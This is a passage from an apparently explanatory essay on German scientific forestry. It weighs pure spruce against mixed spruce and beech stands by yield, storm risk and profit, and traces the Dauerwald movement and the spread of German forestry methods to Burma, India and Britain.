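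In *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, Pretzsch (2005) compares both men's predictions with plots that foresters have measured since the 1870s. Hartig's prediction about wood production was more accurate. On many sites in the temperate and northern zones, pure spruce and pure Douglas fir outproduced every mixture. By age 50 these two species have produced two to four times as much wood as other commercial trees, and at age 100 they still have a smaller lead.

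Pretzsch gives an example of a site where pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of dry wood per hectare and pure beech produces 480. If the two species neither help nor hinder one another, a half-and-half mixture produces 400 + 240 = 640 tonnes, 20 percent less than pure spruce.

He counts in tonnes because a cubic metre of beech contains 0.554 tonnes of dry wood and a cubic metre of spruce only 0.377. The 800 tonnes of spruce come to about 2,120 cubic metres and the 480 tonnes of beech to about 870, so beech produces 60 percent as much as spruce by weight but 41 percent as much by volume. Hartig measured wood by volume, which exaggerated the advantage of spruce for anyone who burned it, because the heat in dry wood depends mostly on its weight. Volume was the better measure for a builder who needed beams.

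### What a mixture has to achieve

Foresters say that a mixture shows relative overyielding when it produces more than the weighted average of the pure stands, which is 640 tonnes in Pretzsch's example. It shows absolute overyielding when it produces more than the better pure stand, which is 800 tonnes. A mixture that produced 700 tonnes would overyield by 9 percent in the relative sense, but an owner who wanted the most wood would still do better with pure spruce.

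To match pure spruce on that site, an even mixture has to beat the average by 25 percent. Pretzsch knew of no spruce and beech stand where the two species had helped each other that much. The mixture needs a smaller gain if beech grows nearly as well as spruce or if the forester adds only a little of it:

| Beech yield compared with spruce | Gain needed with 10% beech | Gain needed with 30% beech | Gain needed with 50% beech |
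|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| 80% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 95% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

The long-term plots for spruce and beech cover 33 stands in nine places, from warm, dry limestone to the cool, wet, acid soils of southern Bavaria. By age 100, stands with 30 to 50 percent beech had produced as little as 70 percent as much as pure spruce on typical spruce land and up to 130 percent as much on the best beech land. But in every study Pretzsch had in 2005, the mixture's yield fell between those of the two pure stands, so a forester on good beech land who cared only about wood should have planted pure beech.

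Mixtures did produce more than pure stands when one species needed a lot of light and the other tolerated shade. Larch lets light through its crown, and spruce can use that light below. In the mountains near Salzburg, larch with spruce produced 22 to 28 percent more than pure spruce and 2 to 13 percent more than pure larch. In southern and central Finland, pine with silver birch also produced more than pure stands of either species.

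### What newer studies changed

Pretzsch soon had to revise his claim that mixtures of spruce and beech always produce more than one pure stand and less than the other. In *Transgressive overyielding in mixed compared with pure stands of Norway spruce*, Pretzsch and Schütze (2008) set up 37 plots in a part of southern Bavaria where the two species grow about equally well. The mixture outproduced both pure stands, as the table would suggest, because when the species are nearly equal, a small gain from mixing is enough to exceed the better one.

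*Comparison between the productivity of pure and mixed stands of Norway spruce* (2010) combined data from 23 long-term plots on land of very different quality. A model fitted to the plots put the growth of spruce and beech mixtures anywhere from 46 percent below to 138 percent above the expected average. Mixtures often outgrew that average on poor sites, where beech eased the spruce's shortage of nutrients. They did so less often on rich sites, where the beech benefited because spruce neighbours competed with it less than other beeches did.

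The largest recent German study is more favourable to mixtures. Pretzsch and Schütze (2021), in *Tree species mixing can increase stand productivity, density and growth efficiency*, measured 63 plots with six combinations of species and found that mixed stands grew 7 to 53 percent more than pure ones. For spruce with beech, their fitted curve implies a gain of about 24 percent when the average trunk is 20 centimetres thick, but only 7 percent at 40 centimetres. These gains are relative to the average of the pure stands, and on the site in Pretzsch's example, neither would lift the mixture above pure spruce.

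They drew a circle around each tree and called the circle mixed if other species made up at least a tenth of it, whereas the older method compared whole stands. They used plots at Freising, near Munich, where Pretzsch had earlier reported that stands with 40 to 50 percent beech produced about 30 percent less than expected. The results for spruce and beech therefore depend partly on how researchers define a mixture.

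The results of worldwide studies also depend on which pure plantations the mixed ones are compared with. Using data from 255 sites, *Multispecies forest plantations outyield monocultures across a broad range of conditions* (Feng, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) found 25.5 percent more wood and foliage above ground in mixed plantations than in the average of the matching pure ones. The gain was largest at about 25 years, which is young for a German spruce stand. In *Young mixed planted forests store more carbon than monocultures*, mixed plantings held 70 percent more carbon than the average pure planting but only 25 percent more than the best one, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant.

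A mixture can also beat the average because one very productive species takes over, which ecologists call a selection effect. *Diversity in Resource Use Strategies Promotes Productivity in Young Planted Tree Species* analysed 83,600 trees in 21 young experiments and attributed 77 percent of the benefit of diversity to selection. If most of the gain comes from one fast-growing species, an owner might get as much wood by planting only that species. Feng and colleagues found almost no selection effect in ordinary plantations, which they explain by noting that foresters already choose productive species. They reason that the gain they measured must therefore come mostly from species using light, water and soil in different ways.

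Trees that die before felling can also reduce the growth advantage of mixed stands. In *Mortality reduces overyielding in mixed Scots pine and European beech stands*, Pretzsch, Heym and colleagues (2023) followed 23 sets of unthinned plots across Europe for six to eight years and found that part of the extra growth was lost this way.

If foresters wanted only wood, they had good reason to plant pure spruce on cool, wet land that suited it, but much less reason to do so on poor soils or where beech grew about as well. Hartig did not know this when he recommended pure stands everywhere, because he had no long-term plots to study.

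### The stands that did not survive

The plot data are biased in favour of pure spruce. Pretzsch points out that when a storm or insects wreck a plot, researchers usually stop measuring it, so the comparisons describe only stands that survived. According to research he cites, spruce stands suffer four times as much storm damage as beech stands, so leaving out wrecked plots hides more losses of spruce than of beech.

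On 26 December 1999, the storm Lothar blew down about 30 million cubic metres of timber in Baden-Württemberg, roughly three times what foresters there normally cut in a year. A series of storms in early 1990 had felled about 70 million cubic metres across Germany. Bark beetles breed in fallen spruce, so a storm can start an outbreak that kills standing trees in the following summers. In the late 1940s, after wartime damage and a severe drought, beetles killed about 30 million cubic metres of spruce in Central Europe.

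These figures are less dramatic when compared with the forest's growth. Baden-Württemberg has about 1.4 million hectares of forest, so Lothar felled a little over 20 cubic metres per hectare on average, or about a year and a half of growth. Owners also sold most of the wood. Lothar did more harm to the steadiness of the supply, which was part of Hartig's goal of the greatest possible constant volume. Foresters had to sell three years' timber in one winter and then cut less for years.

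Mixed stands recover better from damage. Pretzsch compared thinning experiments, in which foresters remove some of the trees, and found that mixtures of spruce and beech produced about as much wood even when foresters halved the density of the stand, because beeches growing in the shade below filled the gaps. Pure spruce produced less after heavy thinning. In the KROOF experiment in Bavaria, researchers kept rain off plots for five years to simulate drought. *Growth and mortality of Norway spruce and European beech* reports that spruce growth suffered much more than beech growth, and that spruce did better with beech neighbours.

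Pretzsch concludes that the "temporarily dazzling" lead of planted pure stands often turns into a deficit once risk is included. He supports this with a simulation of a site in the foothills of the Bavarian Alps. When growing seasons were 2 degrees warmer with 10 percent less rain, simulated spruce growth fell by more than 10 percent. Replacing 30 percent of the spruce with beech could make up the loss. Because the simulation depends on a climate forecast, it is weaker evidence about the first two centuries of scientific forestry than about the next century.

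### Does mixing pay?

The Faustmann formula assumes that every stand survives until the owner fells it. In the invented example used earlier, bare land was worth 1,680 euros per hectare on a 60-year rotation. That value changes a great deal if there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that a storm or insects destroy the stand, leaving nothing to sell, and the owner then replants.

About 74 percent of stands now reach the age of 60. The average harvest over many rotations drops by about 15 percent, from 6.7 cubic metres per hectare a year to 5.7, but the land value drops by 59 percent, to about 680 euros. The owner can limit the loss by felling at 40 years, so that the trees spend less time at risk, which raises the land value to about 790 euros. With a yearly risk of 1 in 100, the best of the four rotations is still 40 years, but the land is worth only about 85 euros.

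The owner's profit is so much more sensitive because most of the income from a stand goes to repay the planting cost with interest. Little is left over, so even a modest loss of timber removes much of the profit. Real owners lose less than in this example because they can sell most of the fallen wood.

Storms damage beech less, but beech also earns much less in a normal year, so the owner has to weigh a smaller risk against a smaller income. Older calculations could not do this well. Knoke and Seifert (2008) criticized them for looking at a single species and leaving out chance, and simulated mixed stands instead. *Bioeconomic modeling of mixed Norway spruce European beech stands* extended their model with survival rates that differed between pure spruce and spruce mixed with beech. It simulated random events many times, with an interest rate of 2 percent. The highest average return came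 from stands in which only 7 percent of the trees were beech, and it was 8 percent above the return from pure spruce. A few beeches reduce growth only slightly, as the first column of the table suggests, but they help the spruces around them survive.

Other simulations still favour pure spruce. *Under storm risk, economic productivity of Norway spruce* (Bourke, Yousefpour and Hanewinkel, 2023) combined a growth model for German forests with a simulation of wind damage. Storms reduced the value of spruce more than that of any other option, but a heavily thinned pure spruce stand was still worth the most. The study left out the beetles that often follow storms, so it probably makes spruce look safer than it is.

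An owner's attitude to risk also matters. *Economic impact of growth effects in mixed stands of Norway spruce* compares Bavarian stands by their Value-at-Risk, here the return that an owner has only a small chance of falling below. Where mixing increased growth, a larger share of beech raised this return. A family that depends on one small wood may sensibly plant more beech than a state with forests in many regions, because the state can absorb the losses from a bad storm in one region.

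Pretzsch adds that owners can also spread the risk by planting separate patches of different species. They would then avoid the work of protecting beech from faster-growing spruce but lose the benefit of beeches filling gaps among the spruces.

Estimates of the losses from storms and insects also depend on how researchers value a half-grown stand. *Economic losses from natural disturbances in Norway spruce forest* (2021) gives estimates from 2,611 to 34,416 euros per hectare, depending on the method. That range is too wide to show that risk alone made pure spruce a bad investment everywhere. The safest conclusion is that, on average, owners would have earned slightly more with some beech among the spruce, and that large areas of pure spruce were probably a mistake even by the treasury's standard.

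### Losses the foresters knew of

The foresters deliberately took grazing, leaf litter and firewood from the villagers. The loss was clear at once from the lawsuits and fines, and the foresters accepted it because they did not work for the villagers.

The foresters also knew that storms were dangerous, as Cotta's warning and their careful order of felling show, but they had no good way to calculate the size of the risk they were taking.

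Soil, water and wildlife are harder to judge. Von Hagen's 1867 book on Prussian forestry drew attention to diversity, protection and recreation, but planners left all three out of their rules. Pretzsch reports that foresters widely believed sustainable timber production would automatically secure every other benefit of the forest. Foresters could have tested this belief. They began to discuss climate, soil, water and habitats as separate goals only after Viktor Dieterich published his theory of forest functions in 1957.

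The belief was partly true. A spruce stand on a stripped heath shades the ground, holds the soil in place and produces more wood than the heath did. But the evidence against it as a general rule is strong. Hua (2022) compared native forests with tree plantations, using 25,950 pairs of measurements from 53 countries. The native forests stored more carbon, provided more water, held the soil far better and supported more wildlife, while the plantations produced more wood. In Germany, this comparison fits land where foresters replaced an old beech wood, but it fits badly where they planted on heath, because there was no native forest left to lose.

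### Losses they did not foresee

Foresters did not know that spruce roots followed channels left by the old broadleaf trees, or that on wet clay these channels would clog. They also could not have known that spruce needles would later catch sulphur from power stations and pass it to the soil.

Plochmann blamed the raw humus under spruce on needles that rot slowly. *Greater accumulation of litter in spruce (Picea abies) compared to beech* concludes that the inherent toughness of the needles is not the cause. If that is right, much of the problem lies in the conditions that a pure spruce stand creates on the forest floor. Adding some beech might change those conditions, so the loss would come partly from growing spruce without other trees.

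The nesting boxes and ant colonies that Scott describes suggest that foresters also came to see the loss of wildlife as harmful to timber production, since birds and ants eat insects that attack trees.

### Two verdicts

Someone defending the foresters can argue that they met their own goal and that the harm fell on other people. The treasury asked for a large and dependable supply of wood, and it got one from land that overuse had worn down. Most later crops held up well, and mixed stands on good spruce land would have produced less. On this view, the foresters understood the forest well enough for their purposes, and they chose timber over grazing without giving the villagers a say. The villagers needed power over that decision. Better measurements would not have helped them, because the officials already knew about the grazing.

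A critic can reply that the foresters promised a permanent supply of wood, so one good century doesn't show that they succeeded. They left out things that helped the timber itself grow, such as old root channels, mild humus and a mix of tree species. On wet clay, yields fell once these were gone. Storms also repeatedly interrupted the steady supply that the normal forest was meant to provide. The faster growth since 1950 doesn't show that the foresters chose well, because the trees they replaced would probably have grown faster too. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* found faster growth in both spruce and beech, based on 36 plots of spruce and 22 of beech.

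The size of the losses helps to decide between them. In Pretzsch's example, pure spruce outproduces the even mixture by a fifth. To erase that lead, storms and insects would have to destroy about a fifth of all the spruce wood before it could be sold. If a storm as bad as Lothar came every twenty years, spruce lost twice as much as the average forest, and nobody sold any of the fallen trees, the storms would destroy about 15 years of growth out of 100, which is still less than a fifth.

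Scientific forestry met its goal for wood on the best spruce land until 2018. It failed on wet clay and on land where beech grew nearly as well as spruce, because losses of that size would erase spruce's lead of 5 or 10 percent. The case that it failed is stronger for profit than for wood, because an owner can lose most of the profit from a stand while losing only a small part of the wood.

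## How did foresters themselves try to correct monoculture?

German foresters argued against pure conifer stands from the start and tried more than once to replace them, but for most of two centuries they changed little in the forests themselves. Fernow, in *A Brief History of Forestry*, puts conifers at 67.5 percent of Germany's forest in 1900. Plochmann's figure for conifers' share of West Germany's forest in the late 1960s is no lower. State forest services began converting spruce stands on a large scale only around 1990.

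### The critics before 1900

As early as 1791, Hartig advised against planting broadleaf trees and conifers together. Cotta defended mixed stands in 1828 with arguments about growth and storms, and added that an owner with several species can meet different kinds of demand.

Hartig's view spread partly because he turned it into instructions. Many of the men who worked under the trained foresters knew little forestry, so his eight rules of 1808 left as little as possible to their judgment. The seventh was to free young trees from "less useful species". Fernow thinks the rules suited only beech forests. Foresters applied them everywhere, and he blames this for making the pure, even-aged forest the ideal and for the loss of much of the mixed forest.

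Pfeil led a reaction against Hartig from about 1830. He had first agreed with Hartig, then argued just as one-sidedly for clear-felling, and finally admitted that different conditions need different treatment. But Pfeil also helped to make pure pine stands cheap to plant. Foresters had been sowing 30 to 60 pounds of seed per acre on unprepared ground or transplanting young trees from the woods, and many of these attempts failed. Pfeil recommended raising pines in seed beds and planting them out at a year old. By about 1840 foresters could plant them with bare roots, without carrying a ball of earth for each tree. According to Fernow, this method led foresters to give up mixed stands over large areas.

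Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, made the fullest case for mixed forests in *Der gemischte Wald* ("The Mixed Forest", 1886). He claimed that they produced more wood, and more valuable wood, than single-species stands. His method was to regenerate a forest in groups. The forester opens a small gap, lets seedlings come up in the shelter of the trees around it, and widens the gap over the years. Different species can start at different times, so each gets the light it needs.

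Gayer drew on a practice of farmers in the uplands of southern Germany, Austria and Switzerland, who removed a few very large trees from their small woods every five to ten years and left the rest to grow. Foresters call the result a selection forest (*Plenterwald*), which has trees of every age on the same hectare. *The origin and beginnings of modern Continuous Cover Forestry in Europe* (Pommerening, Widman and Szmyt) traces this kind of farm forestry back to at least the seventeenth century. Officials mostly disliked it. France outlawed it in 1827 and the Grand Duchy of Baden in 1833, partly because officials feared illegal felling and doubted that anyone could show the wood supply would last.

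Twenty-five years after Gayer's book, Fernow judged that clear-felling had gained the most ground in that time because foresters kept raising the question of money. In 1900 only about 10 percent of Germany's forest was selection forest.

### Möller and the continuous forest

The most ambitious attempt to correct monoculture came from Alfred Möller, who directed the Prussian forestry academy at Eberswalde, near Berlin, until 1921. He called his idea *Dauerwald*, "continuous forest". Foresters cut single trees or small groups and never clear a stand, so trees always cover the ground.

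Möller (1922), in *Der Dauerwaldgedanke*, argued that foresters had borrowed their basic ideas from farming, where they made sense. Rye dies within a year or two even if nobody cuts it, so its life cycle fixes the time of harvest. A tree has no such date, let alone a forest. Yet foresters set a felling age for a whole block of forest and treated it like a slow-growing field of rye. They took out a good deal of wood by thinning, but called this "intermediate" yield because they regarded the final clearance as the real harvest. Möller wanted foresters to go through the forest with an axe every year, choosing trees to cut according to its condition. This yearly cutting would be the harvest, with no final clearance.

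Alfred Möller thought of the forest, including its soil, as a single organism, which clear-felling destroyed. He wanted foresters to cut so lightly that they did not disturb the forest as a whole, and to maintain mixed species, trees of different ages, healthy soil and plenty of standing timber everywhere.

Möller had the same goal as Hartig, a lasting supply of wood, and he wanted German forests to produce more of it. He meant the Dauerwald as a better way to reach that goal, not as a protest against growing timber for its own sake. He allowed planting and did not want to return to nature. He also did not want every wood to become a selection forest, and he expected his principle to produce very different-looking forests in different places.

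Möller claimed more than he could support when he wrote that the Dauerwald would produce more wood than clear-felled forest and that foresters could introduce it everywhere and at once. Yet in the same book he compared clear-felling to a broad, comfortable road and the Dauerwald to a narrow, stony, thorny path. Engel (2026), in *Dauerwald*, lists the conditions Möller set for success. The manager had to love the work, have good training and practical experience, and be free of other duties. A Prussian district forester with several thousand hectares and heavy paperwork rarely met all of these conditions, so introducing the Dauerwald everywhere at once was never realistic.

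Möller presented the idea to the German forestry association at Dessau in 1922, to great acclaim. He died that November, and his followers and opponents then argued for decades about what he had meant.

### The pine estate at Bärenthoren

Möller's showcase was Bärenthoren, an estate of poor pine forest southwest of Berlin. Its owner, Friedrich von Kalitsch, had managed it without clear-felling since 1884. Möller came across it by chance in 1911 and used its records from 1884 to 1913 to show how well the forest had recovered. According to Wikipedia's *Alfred Möller*, he found there the proof of an idea he had already formed while studying fungi. This was a weak test, because he chose the forest for seeming to confirm his idea.

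Wiedemann, whose study of Saxony's spruce had made him the leading expert on stagnating stands, re-examined Bärenthoren and published his results in 1925. He rejected the claim that Kalitsch's method had raised the forest's growth as Möller described, and he called Möller's ideas the second wave of a "Dauerwald storm".

A later Japanese study, *Centenarian continuous-forest concept*, gives a simple reason to doubt the growth figures. Bärenthoren had many young stands when Kalitsch began, and these were bound to put on a lot of wood. In the invented yield table used earlier, a forest made up entirely of 40-year-old spruce holds 200 cubic metres per hectare, and twenty years later it holds 400. Its owner could double his timber without changing anything, but if he had adopted a new method in the first year, he might credit the method. The same forest gains only 110 cubic metres between the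 ages of 80 and 100, so the improvement would then seem to fade. The Japanese study reports that young and middle-aged stands had become scarce at Bärenthoren, and that growth could not be expected to rise further.

Another problem is that if people had raked the litter at Bärenthoren and then stopped, the soil would have recovered under any kind of management. Möller could have separated these causes only by comparing the estate with similar stands clear-felled over the same years.

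Bärenthoren produced good timber. In the Japanese study, 22 percent of it was in the top grade, against 9 percent in the neighbouring forest of Nedlitz. The share rose with thickness, from 46 percent for trunks of 35 to 50 centimetres to 64 percent for thicker ones. Kalitsch's method probably explains some of this, because removing the poor trees and leaving the best ones to grow thick produces better timber. An owner could get part of the same benefit from an ordinary even-aged stand by thinning it carefully and felling it late.

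Later admirers also credited Kalitsch with using self-seeded pines to renew the forest at Bärenthoren, but he valued the seedlings only as cover to protect the soil, not as the next crop. The method has worked better with other trees. Pine needs a lot of light, so its seedlings struggle when foresters remove only a tree here and there. Engel finds that German forest guidelines today mostly use "Dauerwald-like" for beech and other species that tolerate shade, although the idea became famous through a pine forest.

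Gayer and Möller had raised hopes of more wood, but Pretzsch notes that the long-term plots did not fulfill them. In 1951 Wiedemann was still telling silviculturists to make room for "hard facts next to emotions."

### The Dauerwald under the Nazis

The Dauerwald became official policy in 1934, when Hermann Göring was in charge of Germany's forests. Göring also passed a law against forest devastation that year, according to the British magazine The Critic. His head forester, Walter von Keudell, tried to introduce the Dauerwald principle throughout the state forests. Keudell had managed his own estate, east of the Oder, on similar lines since 1902, and Möller had visited it in 1920 and approved. Schmidt (2009), in *Continuous cover forests*, describes the idea's dominance in the 1930s as temporary.

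Part of Dauerwald's appeal was political. *Forestopia* (Imort 2000) shows that reactionary foresters had been presenting the forest as a model for a racially defined German society since about 1910, well before the Nazis took power. A forest in which every member serves the whole suited that propaganda. In 1936 the regime released a film called *Ewiger Wald* ("Eternal Forest"), which flopped. This history made the word "Dauerwald" awkward after the war, but it is little evidence about the method, since farmers had been cutting single trees for centuries and Gayer had argued for mixed forests on the basis of growth and timber.

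The forestry policy lasted about three years. The government wanted Germany to supply its own timber and was planning the whole wood market centrally, while rearmament raised demand. Clear-felling delivers large amounts of wood much faster than removing single trees. Keudell resigned in 1937. The episode shows how easily a government can drop such a policy, but almost nothing about whether the policy would have worked, because three years is only about 3 percent of a pine rotation.

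### From replanting to conversion

By the late 1940s, wartime felling, cutting by the occupying powers, storms and bark beetles had left large areas bare. Foresters needed to cover this land quickly with little money, so they replanted much of it with spruce and pine, which grow well on open ground. Young beech and silver fir suffer from frost and strong sun. Hartig had already instructed foresters to keep the parent trees standing as shelter, but on cleared land that shelter was gone. A forester who wanted beech on a bare hillside often had to grow a hardier species first to protect it.

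Supporters of Möller's approach founded a working group for near-natural forestry, the *Arbeitsgemeinschaft Naturgemäße Waldwirtschaft*, in 1950. Its members, many of them private owners, ran their forests as examples that others could visit. East Germany adopted a related policy of building up the standing timber, but abandoned it at the end of the 1950s for what officials called industrial methods of production. Foresters could also draw on earlier work in the northwest, where Friedrich Erdmann worked from 1892 to 1924 to cure sick forest soil through the choice of species and the way stands were regenerated. Böckmann (2022) traces what became of his woods.

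West German state forest services returned to these ideas in the 1980s. Lower Saxony adopted a programme for long-term ecological forest development in 1990, and other states followed. The thirteen principles of Lower Saxony's programme do not include the word "Dauerwald". In a typical conversion, the forester thins the standing spruces, plants beech or fir underneath, and removes the spruces in stages over several decades.

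According to Germany's third national forest inventory, the area of spruce shrank by 242,000 hectares, or 8 percent, between 2002 and 2012, while the area of broadleaf trees grew by 315,000 hectares. At that rate, replacing all the remaining spruce would take more than a century, though nobody proposed replacing all of it. Planned conversion was slower than these figures suggest, because storms felled some of the spruce. But the figures also leave out some of the conversion done by 2012, because a stand with young beech under old spruce still counts mainly as spruce.

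Figures for continuous forestry as a whole are harder to interpret. Engel cites an estimate that 22 to 30 percent of Europe's forests are managed this way. But Pommerening and colleagues point out that any forest that isn't clear-felled qualifies, even an even-aged wood of pure conifers, so the estimate may include monocultures.

### Why did it take so long?

Much of the delay is due to how slowly trees grow. On a rotation of 100 years, a forester replaces 1 percent of a normal forest each year, so if he stopped planting spruce in 1990, 72 percent of the old spruce would still be standing in 2018. He could go faster by felling young stands early, but this is expensive. In the invented example, a stand sells for twice as much at 60 years as at 40. A loss of 8 percent in ten years is therefore close to the most that foresters could achieve without felling immature timber.

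The rotation cannot explain why the conversion began only in the 1980s. Gayer published in 1886, and if foresters had followed him then, they would have replaced nearly every pure stand by the 1980s.

Money explains more of it. Spruce still earned more than beech in a normal year, and nurseries sold its seedlings cheaply. Sawmills came to specialize in large quantities of uniform logs, and Engel still lists this specialization among the obstacles in Europe, along with subsidies.

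Deer browsing worked against mixed forest even where owners wanted it, because deer prefer the shoots of young oak, beech and silver fir to those of spruce. A forester can plant a mixture and find after ten years that only the spruce has survived. He then has to put up expensive fences or shoot more deer, which hunters often resist. Hans von der Goltz, chairman of the near-natural forestry group, wrote in his preface to the 2021 reprint of Möller's book that owners who want plenty of game will never get a mixed Dauerwald, and that this applies to most of Germany's forest. He leads a campaign for the method, but few foresters would dispute that deer are a serious obstacle.

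Continuous forestry also takes skill, because someone has to decide tree by tree what to fell. Pommerening and colleagues find that staff trained in clear-felling often lack an eye for the individual tree and need time to develop it. A manager can plan clear-felling with a map and a date, and can explain it to a layman.

Officials could easily spot overcutting in an even-aged stand and did not want to lose that advantage. In a selection forest, no area is ever due for felling, so an inspector could not compare the year's cut with a map. Mayr wrote in his silviculture textbook *Waldbau* (1909) that forest planners hated such woods because they upset the calculations and the tidy layout. This is further evidence for Scott's claim about legibility.

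Foresters eventually found another way to check that they were felling no more than the forest could replace. They count trees by trunk thickness instead of dividing the forest into blocks and measuring areas. Suppose a hectare has 160 trees between 10 and 20 centimetres thick, 80 between 20 and 30, 40 between 30 and 40, and 20 thicker ones. The forester fells some of the thickest every few years. If smaller trees grow up to replace them and all four counts are the same ten years later, he has not taken too much. This requires measuring many trees repeatedly. Pommerening and colleagues write that computers made the method much more practical from the late 1970s, shortly before the state programmes began.

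The critics also weakened their case by promising more wood. The plot figures gave foresters with good spruce land a reason to ignore the critics' other arguments, including Cotta's stronger point about storms and insects. Supporters now tend to promise less. At the movement's centenary in 2020, the silviculture professor Christian Ammer listed good reasons to grow mixed forests of uneven age on large areas, but warned that such stands could not do everything at once.

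## What happened when German forestry was taken to India, Britain and the United States?

Germany's forestry profession and measuring methods spread much further than its monocultures did. In Burma, then governed from British India, foresters mostly felled selected teak trees in mixed natural forest, because the man in charge decided that European rules would not work there. Britain planted pure conifers on a large scale, but only after 1919 and mainly on open hill land. In the Blue Mountains of Oregon, foresters tried to turn old pine forest into a "normal forest", with an even spread of tree ages, but got the dense stands of fir they had been trying to prevent.

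Scott judges that German forestry science dominated the field everywhere by 1900. This claim is easier to defend for forestry schools than for forests. Fernow estimated in his history, revised in 1911, that at most 250 million of the temperate zone's roughly 2,500 million acres of productive forest were managed for a continuous yield.

### Counting teak in Burma

Dietrich Brandis, a botanist from Bonn, became superintendent of forests in Pegu, a recently conquered part of British Burma, in January 1856. Michael Mann writes in a biography of Brandis that he arrived knowing nothing about local forest conditions. His employers wanted teak for ships and timber for railways. In 1855, according to *Forestry management in Burma*, the governor-general had decided that all teak should remain state property.

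Brandis began by counting trees along lines through the forest. In his *Report on the Teak Forests of Pegu* (1856), he reported 2,423 teaks at least six feet in girth, or about 80 per square mile. He multiplied that density by the area of all the teak districts and got 584,960 trees. The previous official return had given 43,500, but it left out several regions and relied on Burmese subordinates, whom Brandis suspected of making up their numbers. As a check, his assistant visited every part of a 24-square-mile forest and estimated 83 large teaks per square mile. The two densities were close, but the check covered only one forest, and Brandis warned that many miles had no teak at all.

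Brandis planned to remove one twenty-fourth of the large teak trees each year, so the count determined how much teak the government could sell. By his estimate, that was about 24,400 trees a year, compared with only about 1,800 under the old return.

He split the country into six divisions, to be worked one at a time. Crews would mark every large teak in a division and girdle a quarter of them, cutting a ring through the bark so that the tree died and dried where it stood. Three years later they would fell the dead trees, and in the rainy season elephants would drag the logs to streams. The crews would return about every six years for another quarter.

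A large teak took about 24 years to add a foot of girth, so the trees that already measured between five and six feet would replace the felled ones. If there were fewer of these than of the larger trees, the second 24 years would yield less. Brandis planned to count again at the end of the first 24 years to find out.

He thought scientific forest management on the European model was, for the present, impossible in Burma. Teak grew scattered among faster-growing trees that nobody would buy, so thinning and clear-felling made no sense. Nobody knew how fast teak grew on different soils, and he had no trained assistants. He liked the idea of pure stands but did not think he could impose them. He hoped to overcome these obstacles in time and make the teak forests, "if not actually pure forests, at least more consolidated."

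His temporary system lasted, and *Teak Yield Regulation in the Natural Forests of the Tharrawaddy Forest Division* (Win and Kumazaki, 1998) describes 138 years of felling there by a minimum girth.

### Teak planted by farmers

Local people had already produced some pure teak forest before Brandis arrived. At Emmah, a royal forest of about one square mile held some 1,300 large teaks. The king had forbidden anyone to cut them, and people feared that the forest's spirits would punish anyone who removed even a leaf. They cut the other trees for firewood, so the forest was gradually becoming purer.

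The plantations that Brandis started also depended on a local practice. The Karen, a hill people, cleared and burned a patch of forest, grew crops on it briefly, then moved on. Burmese speakers called such a field a *taungya*. Foresters supplied teak seedlings for the Karen to plant among their crops, so a stand of young teak remained when the farmers left. In another article, Win and Kumazaki credit Brandis with devising the system after watching the Karen farm, and report that it expanded in Tharrawaddy from 1869. U San Dun, a Burmese, was the first forester to carry it out.

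The forest department got its planting and weeding done cheaply, but the farmers could not burn that patch again without destroying the teak. Down To Earth's *Shifting under a colonial past* calls the system "diabolic" because it was meant to turn independent farmers into the foresters' labourers. Officials introduced taungya by persuasion. According to the article, they had ruled out forcing people down to the plains because resistance to British rule was still strong in parts of the countryside.

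### The Indian Forest Act of 1878

Brandis became India's first inspector general of forests in 1864. According to India's National Commission on Agriculture, quoted in PPST Bulletins' *The Story of 'Scientific Forestry' in India* (2011), the new forest officers' first task was to inspect, mark out, survey and map land for reservation. This work made the forests legible, in Scott's sense, well before any large-scale replanting.

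India's Forest Act of 1878 created three classes of forest. Villagers could use reserved forests only in ways officials had expressly allowed, and protected forests in any way officials had not prohibited. Village forests were for communities to use. Families that had always grazed cattle or cut firewood in a forest could become trespassers once the government reserved it, much as German villagers had when the authorities excluded them.

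Ramachandra Guha's *An early environmental debate* (1990) examines how officials argued over the law. Baden Henry Baden-Powell, a British official, held that villagers had only privileges, which the state could withdraw. Brandis thought that long-standing customs gave them rights. Officials in Madras doubted that the state owned the forests at all. Brandis, the German, was more generous to villagers than his British colleague, but the resulting law was closest to Baden-Powell's view.

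Ravi Rajan's *Modernizing Nature* (2006) gives more weight to the foresters' training than Guha does. It argues that they had learned in continental Europe to regard peasants' use of the forest as a threat, and that they adapted what they had learned to tropical conditions. Guha stresses the colonial state's desire for timber and control. The two accounts are compatible, since a state that wanted the forests would find it convenient to hire foresters who already distrusted villagers. Rajan's emphasis fits the way Brandis felled teak, but Guha explains the law better.

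Local officials could also soften the law. In the Himalayan valley of Kullu, the provincial revenue department blocked its strict application by arguing that the district was an exception. But this depended on a dispute between departments, and villagers elsewhere could not count on it.

### Britain plants for the next war

Before the nineteenth century, British woodland consisted mostly of broadleaf trees that people cut back and let regrow. Britain bought much of its other timber abroad. Fernow thought England could apparently do without a serious forest policy because ships could reach it from every direction. A few years later, the First World War made importing timber dangerous, and Britain had to fell much of its own.

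A government committee chaired by Francis Acland proposed planting 1.77 million acres over eighty years, so that Britain could do without timber imports for three years in an emergency. Parliament created the Forestry Commission in 1919 to carry out the work.

Some of Britain's forestry expertise came through India. The first forestry students went from India to Germany and France in 1867, according to Environmental History Resources. William Schlich, a German who succeeded Brandis as inspector general, moved to England in 1885 to train foresters for India, and later taught at Oxford. One of his students there, Roy Robinson, was secretary to Acland's committee and later chaired the Commission for twenty years.

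*Sprucing Up Britain* (Holland 2023), a history thesis, argues that the Commission was a direct extension of colonial practice and calls it "internal colonialism". The careers of Schlich and Robinson support the link to colonial practice. But Scottish landowners and foresters also had their own tradition. The Scottish Arboricultural Society was founded in 1854, two years before Brandis reached Burma, and private estates in Scotland had long planted conifers. The choice of trees was not German either. More than half the trees in Scotland are now Sitka spruce, a species from the Pacific coast of North America that foresters in Burma did not use.

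Britain's Forestry Commission planted conifers as a timber reserve for war, whereas Scott explains the spread of pure conifers by their early profits. Trees planted in 1920 were only 19 years old when the Second World War began, so Britain again had to rely mainly on older private woods. In 1957 an official committee under the scientist Solly Zuckerman concluded that a timber reserve no longer made sense for defence in the nuclear age. Planting continued, now justified by rural jobs and wood for industry.

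Much of this planting was on moorland and rough grazing, so the first crop usually had no fertility from an old forest to use up. Britain is therefore a poor test of Scott's explanation for the weak second crop.

### Three foresters in the United States

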